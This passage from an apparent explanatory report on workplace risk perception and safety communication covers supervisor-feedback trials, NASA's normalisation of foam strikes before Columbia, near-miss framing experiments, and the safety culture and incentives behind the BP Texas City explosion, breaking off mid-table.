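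Each supervisor in the feedback group then had a private session of 30 to 45 minutes with a graduate student, who had about an hour's training for the job. The student showed the supervisor a chart with three bars, one for each topic, and explained that what workers hear can differ from what a supervisor means. The supervisor chose a target height for each bar without advice from the student. Six weeks later they repeated the exercise with new ratings, which brought each supervisor's feedback to a total of at most an hour and a half.

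Workers filled in questionnaires six to eight weeks before the 12-week programme and again six to eight weeks after it. Two outside safety consultants, who did not know which teams were in which group, inspected every team's work area before and after.

| Average score | Feedback group, before → after | Control group, before → after | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in supervisor's talk (1–3) | 1.84 → 2.78 | 1.68 → 1.89 | +0.73 |
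| Speed in supervisor's talk (1–3) | 2.27 → 1.41 | 2.38 → 2.32 | −0.80 |
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 | +0.51 |
| Workers' own safety behaviour (1–5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 | +0.21 |
| Workload (1–5) | 2.75 → 2.37 | 2.73 → 2.64 | −0.29 |
| Teamwork (1–5) | 2.92 → 3.44 | 2.67 → 2.71 | +0.48 |
| Safety inspection (1–10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 | +1.92 |
| Supervisor watches for mistakes (1–5) | 2.78 → 2.81 | 2.79 → 2.77 | +0.05 |

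The ratings of talk come from the two rounds of phone calls. The second round took place before the second feedback session, so the change followed a single session. Before that session, workers in the feedback group thought their supervisor cared more about speed than safety. Afterwards they thought their supervisor cared more about safety, while workers in the control group still thought speed came first.

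Safety climate improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more in the feedback group than in the control group. Workers' own safety behaviour improved by only about 0.3 standard deviations more, partly because it also improved significantly in the control group. Zohar and Polachek suggest that the control workers became more careful because they knew about the project and had answered questions on the phone. Without a control group, the researchers would have credited the feedback with almost twice the effect on behaviour.

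Being observed cannot easily explain the rest of the difference, since the students phoned both groups. But supervisors in the feedback group had set themselves targets and knew their crews were rating them, so some may have learned which remarks would raise their ratings. The inspection scores are more convincing because they did not depend on what workers said about their supervisor. Supervisors in the two groups worked at the same plant and could copy each other, which would have made the measured effect smaller.

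Workers in the feedback group said their supervisors watched for mistakes and broken rules no more than before (last row of the table), which suggests that the supervisors did not get these results by policing their crews.

Zohar and Polachek had predicted the fall in workload, reasoning that workers feel less pressed when their supervisor stops pushing for speed. But the crews may simply have had less to do, which can make work safer even if workers' views don't change. They did not measure output, so it is unclear whether working more safely reduced the plant's production.

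Supervisors at the plant talked more about safety and less about speed, and the safety climate improved a good deal. The Danish foremen also talked more about safety, but they talked about production as much as before, and their safety climate scores hardly moved. Zohar's theory predicts this difference if workers judge how much safety matters relative to speed, not how often supervisors mention it, although the two trials differed in many other ways.

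The paper contains some errors or unexplained steps. It gives averages of 0.77 and 0.84 for teamwork in the supervisors' first-round talk, although the scale starts at 1. It also reports that 313 people completed both questionnaires, but lists 342 under the averages. Neither problem affects the inspection scores, but both are reasons to replicate the study.

### Seeing more danger or accepting less

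The two teams measured talk, climate, behaviour and the state of the workplace. Neither measured risk perception or risk tolerance, so any conclusion about these from the trials is an inference.

Several different changes could produce the same improvement in inspection scores. A supervisor who points out a loose guard raises the risk that workers perceive. One who tells the crew that an order can wait lowers the risk they will accept, like a manager who withdraws the Friday deadline in the earlier example. One who gets the guard repaired makes the job safer without changing the risk workers perceive or the risk they will accept.

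At the metalworking plant, lower risk tolerance is the most natural explanation for the change in behaviour. The feedback sessions gave supervisors no new information about hazards, and talk about speed fell sharply. But Zohar and Polachek wanted supervisors to connect production problems with the relevant safety rules, which also reminds workers of specific dangers and may have raised their perception of risk. Two more questions on the questionnaire, about the chance of getting hurt and whether the worker would skip a precaution to finish on time, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

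### Injuries and later trials

Neither trial counted injuries, but an earlier one that Zohar published in 2002 did. According to Dyreborg and colleagues, it compared two groups, each with about 18 supervisors and 190 workers, and the odds of a minor injury were 75% lower where supervisors had received the programme (odds ratio 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.58). The trial counted injuries that sent someone to the plant's infirmary. The estimated effect is large but imprecise, and some of it could come from workers not reporting small injuries if they thought their supervisor wanted a clean record.

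Other trials have had weaker results. In a second Danish trial, Kines and colleagues coached managers at six metal firms, and the managers also led safety meetings with their workers. Six of the eight aspects of safety on the workers' questionnaire improved at those firms, but seven improved at the eight control firms. The coached firms did somewhat better on observed safety, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

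Researchers tested B-SAFE, a programme of safety communication and recognition, at eight building sites, according to CPWR, a US construction safety research centre. The average safety climate score rose by 1% at the sites with the programme and fell by 1.6% at the others. After statistical adjustment, the estimated effect was 3.28%. By comparison, climate scores at the metalworking plant rose by 18% in the feedback group and 3% in the control group.

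A more recent Swedish trial taught construction site managers to give positive feedback and listen to their workers (Grill, Ulfdotter Samuelsson and colleagues, 2023, *Individualized behavior-based safety-leadership training*). The researchers randomly assigned 68 managers to five training sessions or to none, but could analyse only 35. They included trained managers only if they had attended every session, which favours the keenest managers.

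The managers rated their own conduct, and their workers were not asked to rate it. On a scale from 1 to 7, trained managers' ratings of how often they gave feedback about safety rose from 5.29 to 5.81. Untrained managers' ratings rose from 5.55 to 5.75, so the two groups finished almost level. The gain was clearer for consulting workers beforehand, where trained managers' ratings rose from 5.47 to 6.05, compared with 5.45 to 5.62 for untrained managers. Grill and colleagues tested the change in each group separately, which does not show whether one group changed more than the other.

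An older Swedish study, also in the 2022 review, suggests that it matters whether staff can take part in the discussion. At the telephone company Televerket, one group of drivers went to meetings with talks, films and pamphlets about road safety. Another group met three times in small groups to discuss the dangers and what to do about them. Compared with other drivers, the discussion group had 47% lower odds of an accident (odds ratio 0.53). The group that went to the talks and films did no better, and possibly worse (1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 2.01). The company had also promised to act on the discussion groups' suggestions, so discussion was not the only difference. Drivers may have taken the promise itself as a sign of the company's priorities.

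Dyreborg and colleagues did not pool the results on coaching supervisors because the studies were too different. They conclude from limited evidence that coaching has somewhere between little and moderate effect. Their search ended in July 2015, and their assessment of supervisor coaching does not include the trial at the metalworking plant. *Influence of communication determinants on safety commitment in a high-risk workplace* (Zara, Nordin and Isha, 2023) groups studies of safety communication by theme and does not pool them either.

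Hutchinson, Luria and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes*, pooled 100 samples and found that safety training improved safety knowledge by 0.87 standard deviations but safety participation, such as volunteering for safety activities, by only 0.25. *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety*, a meta-analysis of 157 studies, reports an overall effect of 0.78. These figures mostly concern courses, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a supervisor's daily remarks.

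It is also unclear how long the gains last. Kines and colleagues followed their gangs for up to 16 weeks after the coaching, and Grill and colleagues questioned their managers six weeks after the last session. Zohar and Polachek planned to return to the plant after a year but had to cancel when the company changed owners. As recently as 2026, Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* called for research on the long-term effects of leadership training on safety culture and incident rates. In Zohar and Polachek's theory, a better climate lasts only as long as supervisors keep giving safety the same priority, so a new owner or a large late order could undo it.

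## NASA's near misses: experiments on messages and risky decisions

The trials with supervisors left open whether safety talk changes how dangerous people think a situation is. Other researchers have tested this more directly by telling people about near misses and then watching what they decide. Some participants worked for NASA, which lost the space shuttle Columbia on 1 February 2003. The shuttle broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts, after insulating foam had struck it during launch. The accident followed years of near misses. Foam had come off on most earlier flights too, but none of those shuttles had been lost because of it.

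### How foam strikes came to seem normal

The foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank and kept ice from forming on it. NASA's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew, partly because a lightly pressed thumbnail could mark parts of the heat shield. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), debris hit Columbia on its first flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had a hard time clearing the shuttle to fly if they had known about the debris in advance.

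But the flights continued, and shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. The Board found that with each safe landing, NASA's engineers and managers increasingly saw foam loss as inevitable, and as either unlikely to endanger the shuttle or an acceptable risk. So some may have perceived less risk, and others may have tolerated more.

In 1992, two NASA offices described the risk from foam loss differently. That June, a piece of foam measuring about 26 by 10 inches came off the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the struts that joined the tank to the shuttle, and left the largest area of tile damage NASA had seen. Each office had to explain why the shuttle could fly again. One called the damage an "accepted flight risk", and the other wrote that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue".

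Under NASA's definitions, an accepted risk was a known threat that engineers could not completely eliminate but considered tolerable and unlikely to recur. A problem that was not a safety-of-flight issue posed no threat to the crew or the vehicle. Engineers who read the first office's explanation would therefore learn that NASA had decided to live with a danger, while those who read the second's would learn that there was no danger. Both labels required NASA to understand the problem, and the Board concluded that it did not.

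When NASA listed an event as an "in-flight anomaly", somebody had to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. NASA had given this label to every earlier loss of bipod foam it knew about. In October 2002 the bipod ramp lost another large piece, and the group that reviewed launch photographs recommended the same label. Managers refused and asked for a study of the cause instead. The study was due on 5 December, after the next shuttle's planned launch on 10 November, and the deadline then slipped until after Columbia's planned return.

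The Board believes that a more serious classification might have kept Columbia on the ground, or changed how managers reacted when foam hit it three months later. It also found that managers wanted to finish a section of the International Space Station on time. This pressure could have made them accept more risk, as the Friday deadline did in the invented example, so the refusal can't be attributed to misperception alone.

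### Normalisation of deviance

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. People in an organisation see a departure from expected performance, find a reason to carry on, and after enough repetitions regard the departure as normal and acceptable. Vaughan had earlier studied the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, which followed years of damage to the O-ring seals in its booster rockets. She then worked on the staff of the Columbia investigation and found the same pattern.

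Vaughan explains why the engineers did not see these events as warnings when the crew returned safely. When a flight with little or no damage followed a bad one, they concluded that they had fixed the problem. Sometimes the damage was worse than any they had seen, but the circumstances were so unusual that they did not expect it again. When the same damage kept recurring, they took the repetition as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

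This could happen without anyone hiding information. Vaughan notes that everyone at NASA knew about the foam and the O-rings. But senior reviewers relied on the project teams for engineering analysis, and those teams sent up their conclusions along with their evidence. Senior reviewers therefore learned of the problem together with a judgement that it was safe to fly. Even frequent upward communication can fail to correct a mistake if each level passes on the previous level's interpretation.

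Vaughan points out that NASA's staff always stopped flights to fix problems that clearly threatened to destroy a shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. When a problem was ambiguous and the shuttle seemed to be surviving it, they kept to the schedule. This suggests that they misjudged these particular risks rather than being willing to take almost any risk.

Histories of accidents can mislead, though. In *What Kind of Near-miss Was Ebola*, a column for industrial hygienists, risk communication consultant Peter Sandman (2014) warns about hindsight bias. He points out that investigators look for earlier near misses after a serious accident and almost always find some, but nobody catalogues the ones that no accident followed. The shuttle had anomalies on every mission, and most never destroyed anything. To learn whether near misses themselves make people bolder, researchers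 need to compare people who hear about one with people who do not.

### Experiments with students and NASA staff

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) first asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failed one or a near miss, in which the mission escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, but their ratings of the manager whose mission failed differed significantly. NASA staff and students gave similar ratings, so experience at NASA did not protect people from judging this way.

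If real organisations judge managers in the same way, they unintentionally send their staff a message about risk. Staff see colleagues take a risk, escape by luck and keep their good reputation. Like the workers in Zohar's research, they can learn from this what the organisation rewards, regardless of its safety policy.

Dillon and Tinsley then had participants make decisions for a simulated Mars rover that could suffer serious wheel damage. In one experiment, all participants received data about the chance of failure. The only difference between the near-miss and control groups' screens was an extra paragraph about earlier near misses, which the near-miss group saw. Dillon and Tinsley also built a computer version in which students entered the rover's operations day by day, could look up estimates of wheel damage, and received payoffs.

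People who had read about near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option. They also felt that the risk was lower, although they did not necessarily think failure was less probable. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish felt risk from statistical risk. They suggest that people form the feeling through quick associations, in this case with past success, and estimate the probability by applying rules.

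This result is hard to classify as a change in either perception or tolerance. Someone who thinks a rover is as likely to break down as before, but now drives it anyway, has accepted a greater judged risk. By the definitions used so far, that person's tolerance has changed. Dillon and Tinsley describe it as lower perceived risk because the person feels safer. The Korean factory survey raised a similar problem when it combined the judged chance of an accident with worry about getting hurt.

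People in the near-miss group took more risk even though they already had the failure data, so misremembering the odds alone does not explain their choices. A safety notice that only states the correct odds may therefore not be enough to offset the comfort of an earlier escape.

In later experiments on hurricanes by some of the same researchers, people who heard that an earlier storm had passed without harm were less likely to take protective measures than people who heard nothing about earlier storms. They were also more optimistic, which statistically accounted for at least part of their choice, but the two groups did not differ in their general willingness to take risks. A near miss therefore seems more likely to make people expect that a particular danger will turn out well than to make them more willing to take risks in general.

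The researchers found the same effect on decisions about flood insurance, including among people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters. Given this result and the ratings by NASA staff, the effect is probably not limited to students who know little about hazards.

### A disaster that did not happen, or one that almost did

A writer describing a near miss can emphasise either that something went wrong or that nobody was hurt. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested how people make decisions when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The decisions were about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

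Participants who saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of the next situation and took fewer precautions. This effect disappeared among those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened, and they took more precautions than the first group. The pattern held in all three settings and among people with different amounts of real experience with the hazard.

Sandman calls the reassuring kind of near miss "resilient" and the alarming kind "vulnerable". In his summary of the research, people who hear about a vulnerable near miss are about as likely to take precautions as people who have heard about no near miss at all.

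Some invented numbers show why the comparison group matters. Suppose 60 out of 100 people take a precaution when they know of no near miss, 40 do so after a resilient account and 60 after a vulnerable one. The vulnerable account raises precautions by 20 percentage points, or half, compared with the resilient one, but has no effect compared with no account. Both comparisons are correct, but the second shows that the vulnerable wording only prevented the drop that a reassuring, resilient account would have caused.

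Keeping near misses quiet would be a mistake where staff already know what happened, even though the better notice gains nothing over silence in these experiments. A crew that watched a load fall without hurting anyone has already been reassured by the experience, and silence will not undo that. A notice also has uses that these experiments do not measure, such as getting other sites to check the same equipment.

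Showing damage may matter as much as the wording of a message. In the hurricane experiments, people took fewer precautions after a near miss with no bad consequences, but not when its description included something clearly negative. A photograph of a crushed workbench might therefore encourage more caution than another paragraph about vigilance, though nobody tested that message.

### One event, two notices

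Suppose a crane in a workshop drops a heavy pump. Two fitters had been working directly below until a minute earlier, when they left to fetch a tool. The company could send its staff either of these notices, and every statement in both would be true.

> **Notice A.** A pump fell during a lift in bay 3 on Tuesday. Nobody was hurt. The crew stopped work at once and made the area safe within four minutes. We thank them for their quick response.

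> **Notice B.** A pump fell during a lift in bay 3 on Tuesday and landed where two fitters had been working a minute earlier. They had left to fetch a tool. No barrier or rule kept them out of the area. The sling had a cut that the morning check missed.

Notice A is about how well the crew coped, but their response did not prevent any injuries, because the pump had already landed when they reacted. A reader of Notice A could reasonably conclude that the company's safeguards had worked. Notice B makes clear that the fitters were lucky.

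The difference can be put in numbers. Suppose somebody is under the crane for 30% of the time it is lifting, and that drops are equally likely at any moment. The chance that a drop finds somebody underneath is then 30%. If the workshop has two drops a year, the chance that at least one of them finds somebody underneath is:

1 − 0.7² = 0.51

A worker who reads only Notice A has no reason to suspect that the chance is close to 51% a year. Notice B does not give the figure either, but it includes the facts a worker would need to start estimating it, namely that people do stand there and nothing stops them.

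Sandman would probably prefer Notice B. He advises employers to emphasise how close the accident came and to play down how well people coped. He also advises them to show, if true, that the behaviour leads to real accidents often enough to worry about. For the crane, that might mean adding how many dropped loads at similar workshops had injured someone.

His advice doesn't suit every near miss, because some show that a safeguard works. If a locked barrier had kept the fitters out of the area where the pump fell, a notice that dwelt on how easily they could have died would make staff overestimate the risk of working near the crane. It might also obscure the useful lesson, which is to keep the barrier locked. A well-calibrated notice has to state what prevented the harm and whether it would do so again.

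Notice B is also weak because it tells the fitters that they are in danger but not what to do. According to Witte's model, some frightened readers will then avoid thinking about the danger. A better version would add that the company has fenced off the area, or that anyone may stop a lift when someone is underneath. All of this depends on somebody reporting the dropped pump, and researchers have closely studied the problem of unreported incidents in hospitals.

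### Messages about what the organisation values

Incident notices reach people after someone has recognised a near miss. In *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley, Peter Madsen and Edward Rogers used a database of anomaly reports from NASA's unmanned missions to study whether broader messages help people recognise near misses. They expected people in a better safety climate to pay more attention to how a success came about, not only to the success itself.

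From 1989 to 2010, NASA reported more near misses when the safety climate was better and when more was at stake in the project, according to Design World's *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (2014). Safety climate here means the emphasis that leaders placed on safety relative to goals such as efficiency. The two factors were separately associated with more reporting, and they also interacted.

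More reports could mean that staff noticed more near misses, that they felt freer to report what they had always noticed, or that more things were going wrong. NASA's missions, budgets and reporting systems could also have changed in other ways over such a long period.

The follow-up laboratory experiments address part of this problem, because the participants have no career at NASA to protect and the researchers control what happened on the mission they read about. In these experiments, too, emphasizing either safety or the project's importance made people more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success. This is better evidence that such messages change what people notice. The messages correct the mistake that participants made in 2008, when they rated a lucky manager like a successful one.

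People who recognise a near miss don't necessarily act more cautiously afterwards. Emphasising a project's importance may make them examine a lucky result more closely, but it could also make them less cautious because it raises the value of finishing. On Hunter's account, people accept more risk for a goal they value more, and NASA's managers thought the space station was important. A message about high stakes is probably safer if it describes the consequences of failure rather than how much everyone needs a success.

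Madsen told Design World that leaders have to back up their words, because employees are good at picking up what managers really value. This agrees with Zohar's account but goes beyond what the laboratory experiments tested, because their participants had no history with the organisation and could not see its leaders contradict themselves. The article also suggests that companies can avert disasters in this way. The NASA data measure how often people reported near misses, not whether disasters were prevented, though reporting may help to prevent them.

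### When it makes sense to feel safer

Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable, depending on what people already knew about the risk. If they know a die is fair, the chance of a six is still one in six after a roll that avoids it. But if they don't know how the die is weighted, a long run without a six is a good reason to think that sixes are rare.

Sandman uses this difference to explain why safety professionals and other staff disagree. The professionals believe they know roughly how many near misses occur for each accident, so they take more near misses as a sign that an accident is more likely. Other staff don't know the ratio, so when they have almost blown up a tank hundreds of times without an explosion, they reasonably suspect that those events were not so close to disaster.

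Both can be right at once, as another invented example shows. A crew thinks it equally likely that 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 of its near misses will end in an accident, which averages 5.5%. It expects one near miss a year. Instead it has six in the first year, all harmless. Six harmless outcomes have a probability of 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 if the true figure is 1 in 10, and 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94 if it is 1 in 100. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the true figure is 1 in 10 falls from 50% to:

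0.53 / (0.53 + 0.94) ≈ 36%

The average chance that the next near miss ends in an accident falls from 5.5% to about 4.2%, so the crew should worry a little less about each one. But if near misses continue at six a year, the expected number of accidents rises from 0.055 to about 0.25 a year, so the crew should feel considerably less safe about the job as a whole.

The shuttle's safe returns after earlier foam losses were weak evidence that losing foam was safe. Investigators later confirmed six flights before Columbia's last on which the bipod ramp had shed foam, but NASA had noticed only four of them at the time. If the chance of losing the shuttle was the same each time, four harmless cases are statistically compatible with a chance as high as 53% per case, because four in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). By the same standard, six harmless cases are compatible with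 a chance as high as 39%.

Most debris strikes involved small pieces, though the Board describes fragments ranging from the size of popcorn to the size of a briefcase. Counting strikes of all sizes together makes the record look far more reassuring. By then around a hundred shuttle flights had ended safely despite debris damage, and a hundred harmless cases would put the upper limit on the risk at about 3%. NASA staff came to call foam strikes "in-family", meaning within their previous experience, and this label encouraged them to use the long record of minor damage as evidence about large pieces.

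Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants in the rover experiments felt safer after near misses because they had reasonably updated their estimate of the probability of failure. The participants had failure data, so the near misses should have added little information, but a sensible person may distrust an official figure and count past survival as evidence against it. However, people who reason this way should lower their estimate of the probability, and the participants felt safer without necessarily doing so.

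Sandman notes that safety professionals are prone to the opposite mistake of thinking that a run of near misses makes an accident "overdue". If the chance of an accident is fixed, earlier near misses do not raise it. NASA's engineers would have been wrong to think that the next foam strike had to be the fatal one, and a notice that relies on this idea will lose credibility each time nothing happens.

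### From a short scenario to a real job

The experiments are good at isolating the effect of a message. When two groups read the same material except for one paragraph, that paragraph is a far more plausible cause of the difference in their choices than any cause the surveys of oil workers and miners could identify. But participants chose only once or a few times, in a made-up situation, with no supervisor, no colleagues to consult and no memory of having seen the equipment fail. Payoffs gave some students a reason to take the simulated rover seriously, but they had little to lose if they lost it.

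The effect could be weaker in real life, because engineers have time to examine the damage and ask how close it came to causing a disaster, which participants reading a paragraph cannot do. But it could also be stronger, because NASA's engineers faced a launch schedule and saw safe landings for more than twenty years, so they had many more chances to grow comfortable than anyone in a laboratory.

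Evidence from real decisions is mixed. Sandman calls the research on near misses unequivocal, but much of it comes from a small group of researchers who often work together. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, is more cautious and accepts that a narrow escape may or may not make people prepare for the next disaster. She cites Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of two hurricanes in 1996. Bertha threatened South Carolina but hit North Carolina instead, and Fran followed. Dow and Cutter found no sign that the first alarm had made people less willing to evacuate for the second.

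That study shows that an effect on a short questionnaire may not appear when people have to decide whether to leave their homes. It does not refute the experiments, because residents who hear a warning and then watch a storm go elsewhere may consider it a false alarm, whereas people at work may think they have tested a safeguard and found it holds. A large employer could learn more by sending two accurate versions of the same incident notice to randomly chosen sites and counting how many crews check their slings.

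## BP Texas City: workers who saw the danger and kept working

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, killed 15 people and injured 180. Consultants had surveyed the staff a few months earlier and found that many feared this kind of accident. Because the survey was done before the explosion, it is better evidence of how staff saw the risk than the recollections investigators usually have to rely on.

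Two inquiries into the explosion reported in 2007. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, investigated the causes and published its findings in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). On the board's urgent recommendation, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) to examine safety culture at its five US refineries. It is usually called the Baker Panel, after its chairman, former US Secretary of State James Baker. Under its charter, the panel was not to investigate the causes of the explosion or assign blame.

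The explosion happened while operators were restarting a unit after maintenance. They overfilled a tower, its relief valves opened, and flammable liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour then caught fire. All 15 people who died were contractors. BP had put occupied trailers dangerously close to running equipment and did not clear the area before the restart.

### What staff told the consultants

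The refinery's manager, Don Parus, commissioned the survey after an accident in September 2004 that killed two workers. He wanted the "brutal facts" about employees' attitudes, according to *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*, a report in the safety trade magazine ISHN. The consultants, the Telos Group, surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, 69 of them supervisors. They reported in January 2005.

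Employees ranked "making money" as management's top priority and "people" as its lowest. One wrote that rewards went mainly to saving money, while safety earned "a pat on the back", according to the Houston Chronicle (2005). Telos concluded that meeting production and budget targets was recognized and rewarded before anything else.

The consultants also found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". They told managers they had never seen such intense worry among the people closest to the equipment. Parus told BP's London headquarters that most workers felt the plant was unsafe, according to ISHN's *BP's own experts knew of risks at Texas plant* (2006).

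The Chemical Safety Board's account of the survey gives no figure for how likely workers thought they were to be killed. Eight days before the explosion, however, managers warned in the refinery's safety plan that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

That forecast was roughly in line with the site's history. In November 2004, managers had shown supervisors photographs of the 23 workers killed there since 1974, an average of about 0.77 deaths a year. If deaths came one at a time and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in 18 months would be:

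1 − e^(−0.77 × 1.5) ≈ 68%

The true figure would be somewhat lower, because some accidents killed more than one person.

The risk to any one worker was much smaller. About 4,550 employees and contractors worked at the site in 2006. If the workforce had always been that size, the average person's chance of dying there was about 1 in 6,000 a year. A worker could reasonably expect a death at the refinery soon and still think the victim would almost certainly be someone else. On the same assumption about workforce size, the 2005 explosion alone killed about 1 in 300 of them.

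### Fearing an explosion without knowing where

Unawareness of the danger alone can't explain why employees kept coming to work. But someone who fears an explosion in general may not know which job is about to cause one. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid in the tower was 158 feet deep, but the control room screen showed 7.9 feet. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that managers and operators did not understand the risk of major accidents well enough.

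In a report quoted by the Baker Panel, BP's own investigators agreed, writing that poor awareness of hazards had led people at Texas City to accept considerably more risk than people at comparable plants. This seems to contradict the Telos survey, unless staff feared the refinery as a whole but underestimated the danger of particular jobs.

Some contractors may not have known about the restart. In ISHN's *Fatal BP blast* (2005), a contractor's safety supervisor says BP never warned him or others that the unit was about to start up. If he is right, people in the area had no chance to accept or refuse that risk.

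Overfilling the tower had also become common. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the level gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups. Operators did not report this, and managers did not check the computer records. As with the shuttle's foam strikes, the start-ups that ended safely may have made overfilling seem normal.

### Why they stayed and why they carried on

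Keeping a dangerous job is a different decision from carrying on with an unsafe task, and the same explanation need not fit both.

People probably kept their jobs largely because of the pay. In the week of the explosion, workers told the Sun Journal that experienced refinery staff earned $25 to $30 an hour, about three times the average for other work in the town. More than 2,000 people had applied the last time BP had about 50 openings. Someone who accepts a yearly risk of 1 in 6,000, or even a much higher one, for three times the pay is not necessarily reckless.

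Some people did leave. One local man told the paper he had given up refinery work after "one too many close calls". The Telos survey could not include people who had already quit, so it probably over-represented workers who were more willing to tolerate the danger or had fewer alternatives. The same may be true of surveys at AI developers, where some staff think the risk is high but stay.

Hourly pay is a weaker explanation for carrying on with an unsafe task, since a worker earns the same wage after stopping to have a gauge repaired. But BP paid bonuses to all refinery workers, based partly on financial results and how much of the time equipment was available. The Baker Panel found that some BP refineries also rewarded staff for finishing maintenance shutdowns on schedule, and warned that this could encourage risk-taking.

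There is also good evidence that workers were resigned to the danger. Telos heard many stories of dangerous conditions that continued after staff had pointed them out, because "the unit cannot come down now". By the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only 33% of the actions recommended after investigations of incidents such as leaks and fires. Some managers later admitted to the Baker Panel that workers had stopped raising concerns because they believed nothing they said mattered. These workers resemble the avoidant group in Real's study, who see a danger but feel unable to deal with it.

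A presentation called "Safety Reality" may have made this worse. At the November 2004 meeting where it was given, supervisors saw the photographs of the dead and read on a slide that Texas City was not a safe place to work. The message was frightening, and the recommended remedy was mainly to follow the rules. Supervisors could not fix corroded pipes or understaffing that way, so in Witte's terms the presentation raised the threat much more than it raised efficacy.

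Many workers probably also felt unable to stop a job. In the Baker Panel's 2006 survey, 43% of Texas City operators did not believe they could challenge refinery management over process safety without fear of negative consequences. But lack of power doesn't fully explain why work continued, because people with more authority carried on too. The safety manager wrote in February 2005 that the site was "on the verge of something bigger happening". Managers knew before the restart that the tower's level transmitter, its sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty, but the restart went ahead without repairs.

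Budgets and rewards help explain why both groups carried on. In late 2004, BP's refining leaders called for a 25% cut in the 2005 budget. Parus argued the cut was too deep and got less than half of it restored. He said news of the cut had made staff doubt whether managers were sincere about changing the culture. Telos credited him with a strong commitment to safety but found that the lack of money for severe hazards undermined it. Zohar's theory predicts that staff would give more weight to the cut than to anything Parus said.

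In October 2004 the managers told senior executives that the site's problems were mainly casual attitudes to rules and "personal risk tolerance". The Telos consultants thought management's tolerance of bad equipment must contribute to the tolerance they saw in individual workers. If so, discipline alone would do little, because workers would keep seeing their managers accept larger risks than the ones workers were punished for taking.

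None of this evidence shows how much each explanation contributed, and they probably reinforced one another. A worker who doesn't expect a repair has less reason to challenge a supervisor, particularly if a delay could cost the crew its bonus.

### Why a falling injury rate was misleading

Refineries distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as slips, falls and car crashes, which usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which are much rarer but can kill many people. BP's messages and targets were mostly about personal safety.

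BP had a sensible reason to focus on personal safety. In 2003, vehicle accidents caused 70% of deaths among its employees and contractors, so a campaign for safer driving could save lives. The Baker Panel objected to executives taking falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, but it did not criticise BP for working on personal safety.

An invented example shows why these rates are a poor measure of explosion risk. A plant has 100 minor injuries a year and a 2% yearly chance of an explosion that would injure 180 people and kill 15. Managers run a campaign that halves the minor injuries but also put off repairs, which doubles the chance of an explosion.

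| Yearly average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injuries | 100 | 50 |
| Chance of an explosion | 2% | 4% |
| Expected injuries, including explosions | 103.6 | 57.2 |
| Expected deaths from explosions | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The injury total falls by almost half, even counting explosions, but expected deaths from explosions double. The next year has a 96% chance of passing without an explosion, so the managers will probably see only the improvement.

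In July 2004, Texas City managers reported the site's "best ever" injury rate to a senior executive. But leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same period, the share of process safety actions completed fell from 95% to 79%. The manager responsible noted that this decline followed a 2003 decision to stop counting these actions towards bonuses.

The reported injury rate may have been lower than the true rate. Bonuses depended partly on keeping it low, which gave people a reason not to report injuries. BP's investigators found no direct evidence of deliberate under-reporting, but according to the refinery's 2005 safety plan, staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences.

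Workers noticed the imbalance and told Telos that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophes. The consultants suggested that injuries counted for or against managers immediately, whereas the consequences of skimping on maintenance might come later, when someone else was in charge. Texas City had eight plant managers in about six years, so a manager could realistically expect to have left by then.

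The workers' fear reached senior management in February 2005, when two executives saw a presentation that covered the Telos findings and the three deaths of 2004. According to the Chemical Safety Board, BP's head of refinery safety said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved.

On 17 March, six days before the explosion, Parus gave supervisors a similarly mixed message. He summarised the Telos findings, but also told them that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever", that the refinery had just made a record profit of over $1 billion, and that BP's head of refining had raised their bonus scores.

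### How operators and managers differed

In May 2006 the Baker Panel surveyed employees and contractors at all five of BP's US refineries. Of 10,298 people, 7,451 responded to 65 statements about process safety. The table gives the percentage of Texas City respondents who took the unfavourable view.

| View of process safety at Texas City | Operators | Maintenance technicians | Contractors | Operations managers |
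|---|---|---|---|---|
| It comes second to production in my work group | 33% | 37% | 46% | 7% |
| After an incident, management is not more concerned with fixing hazards than with blame | 46% | 44% | 15% | 17% |
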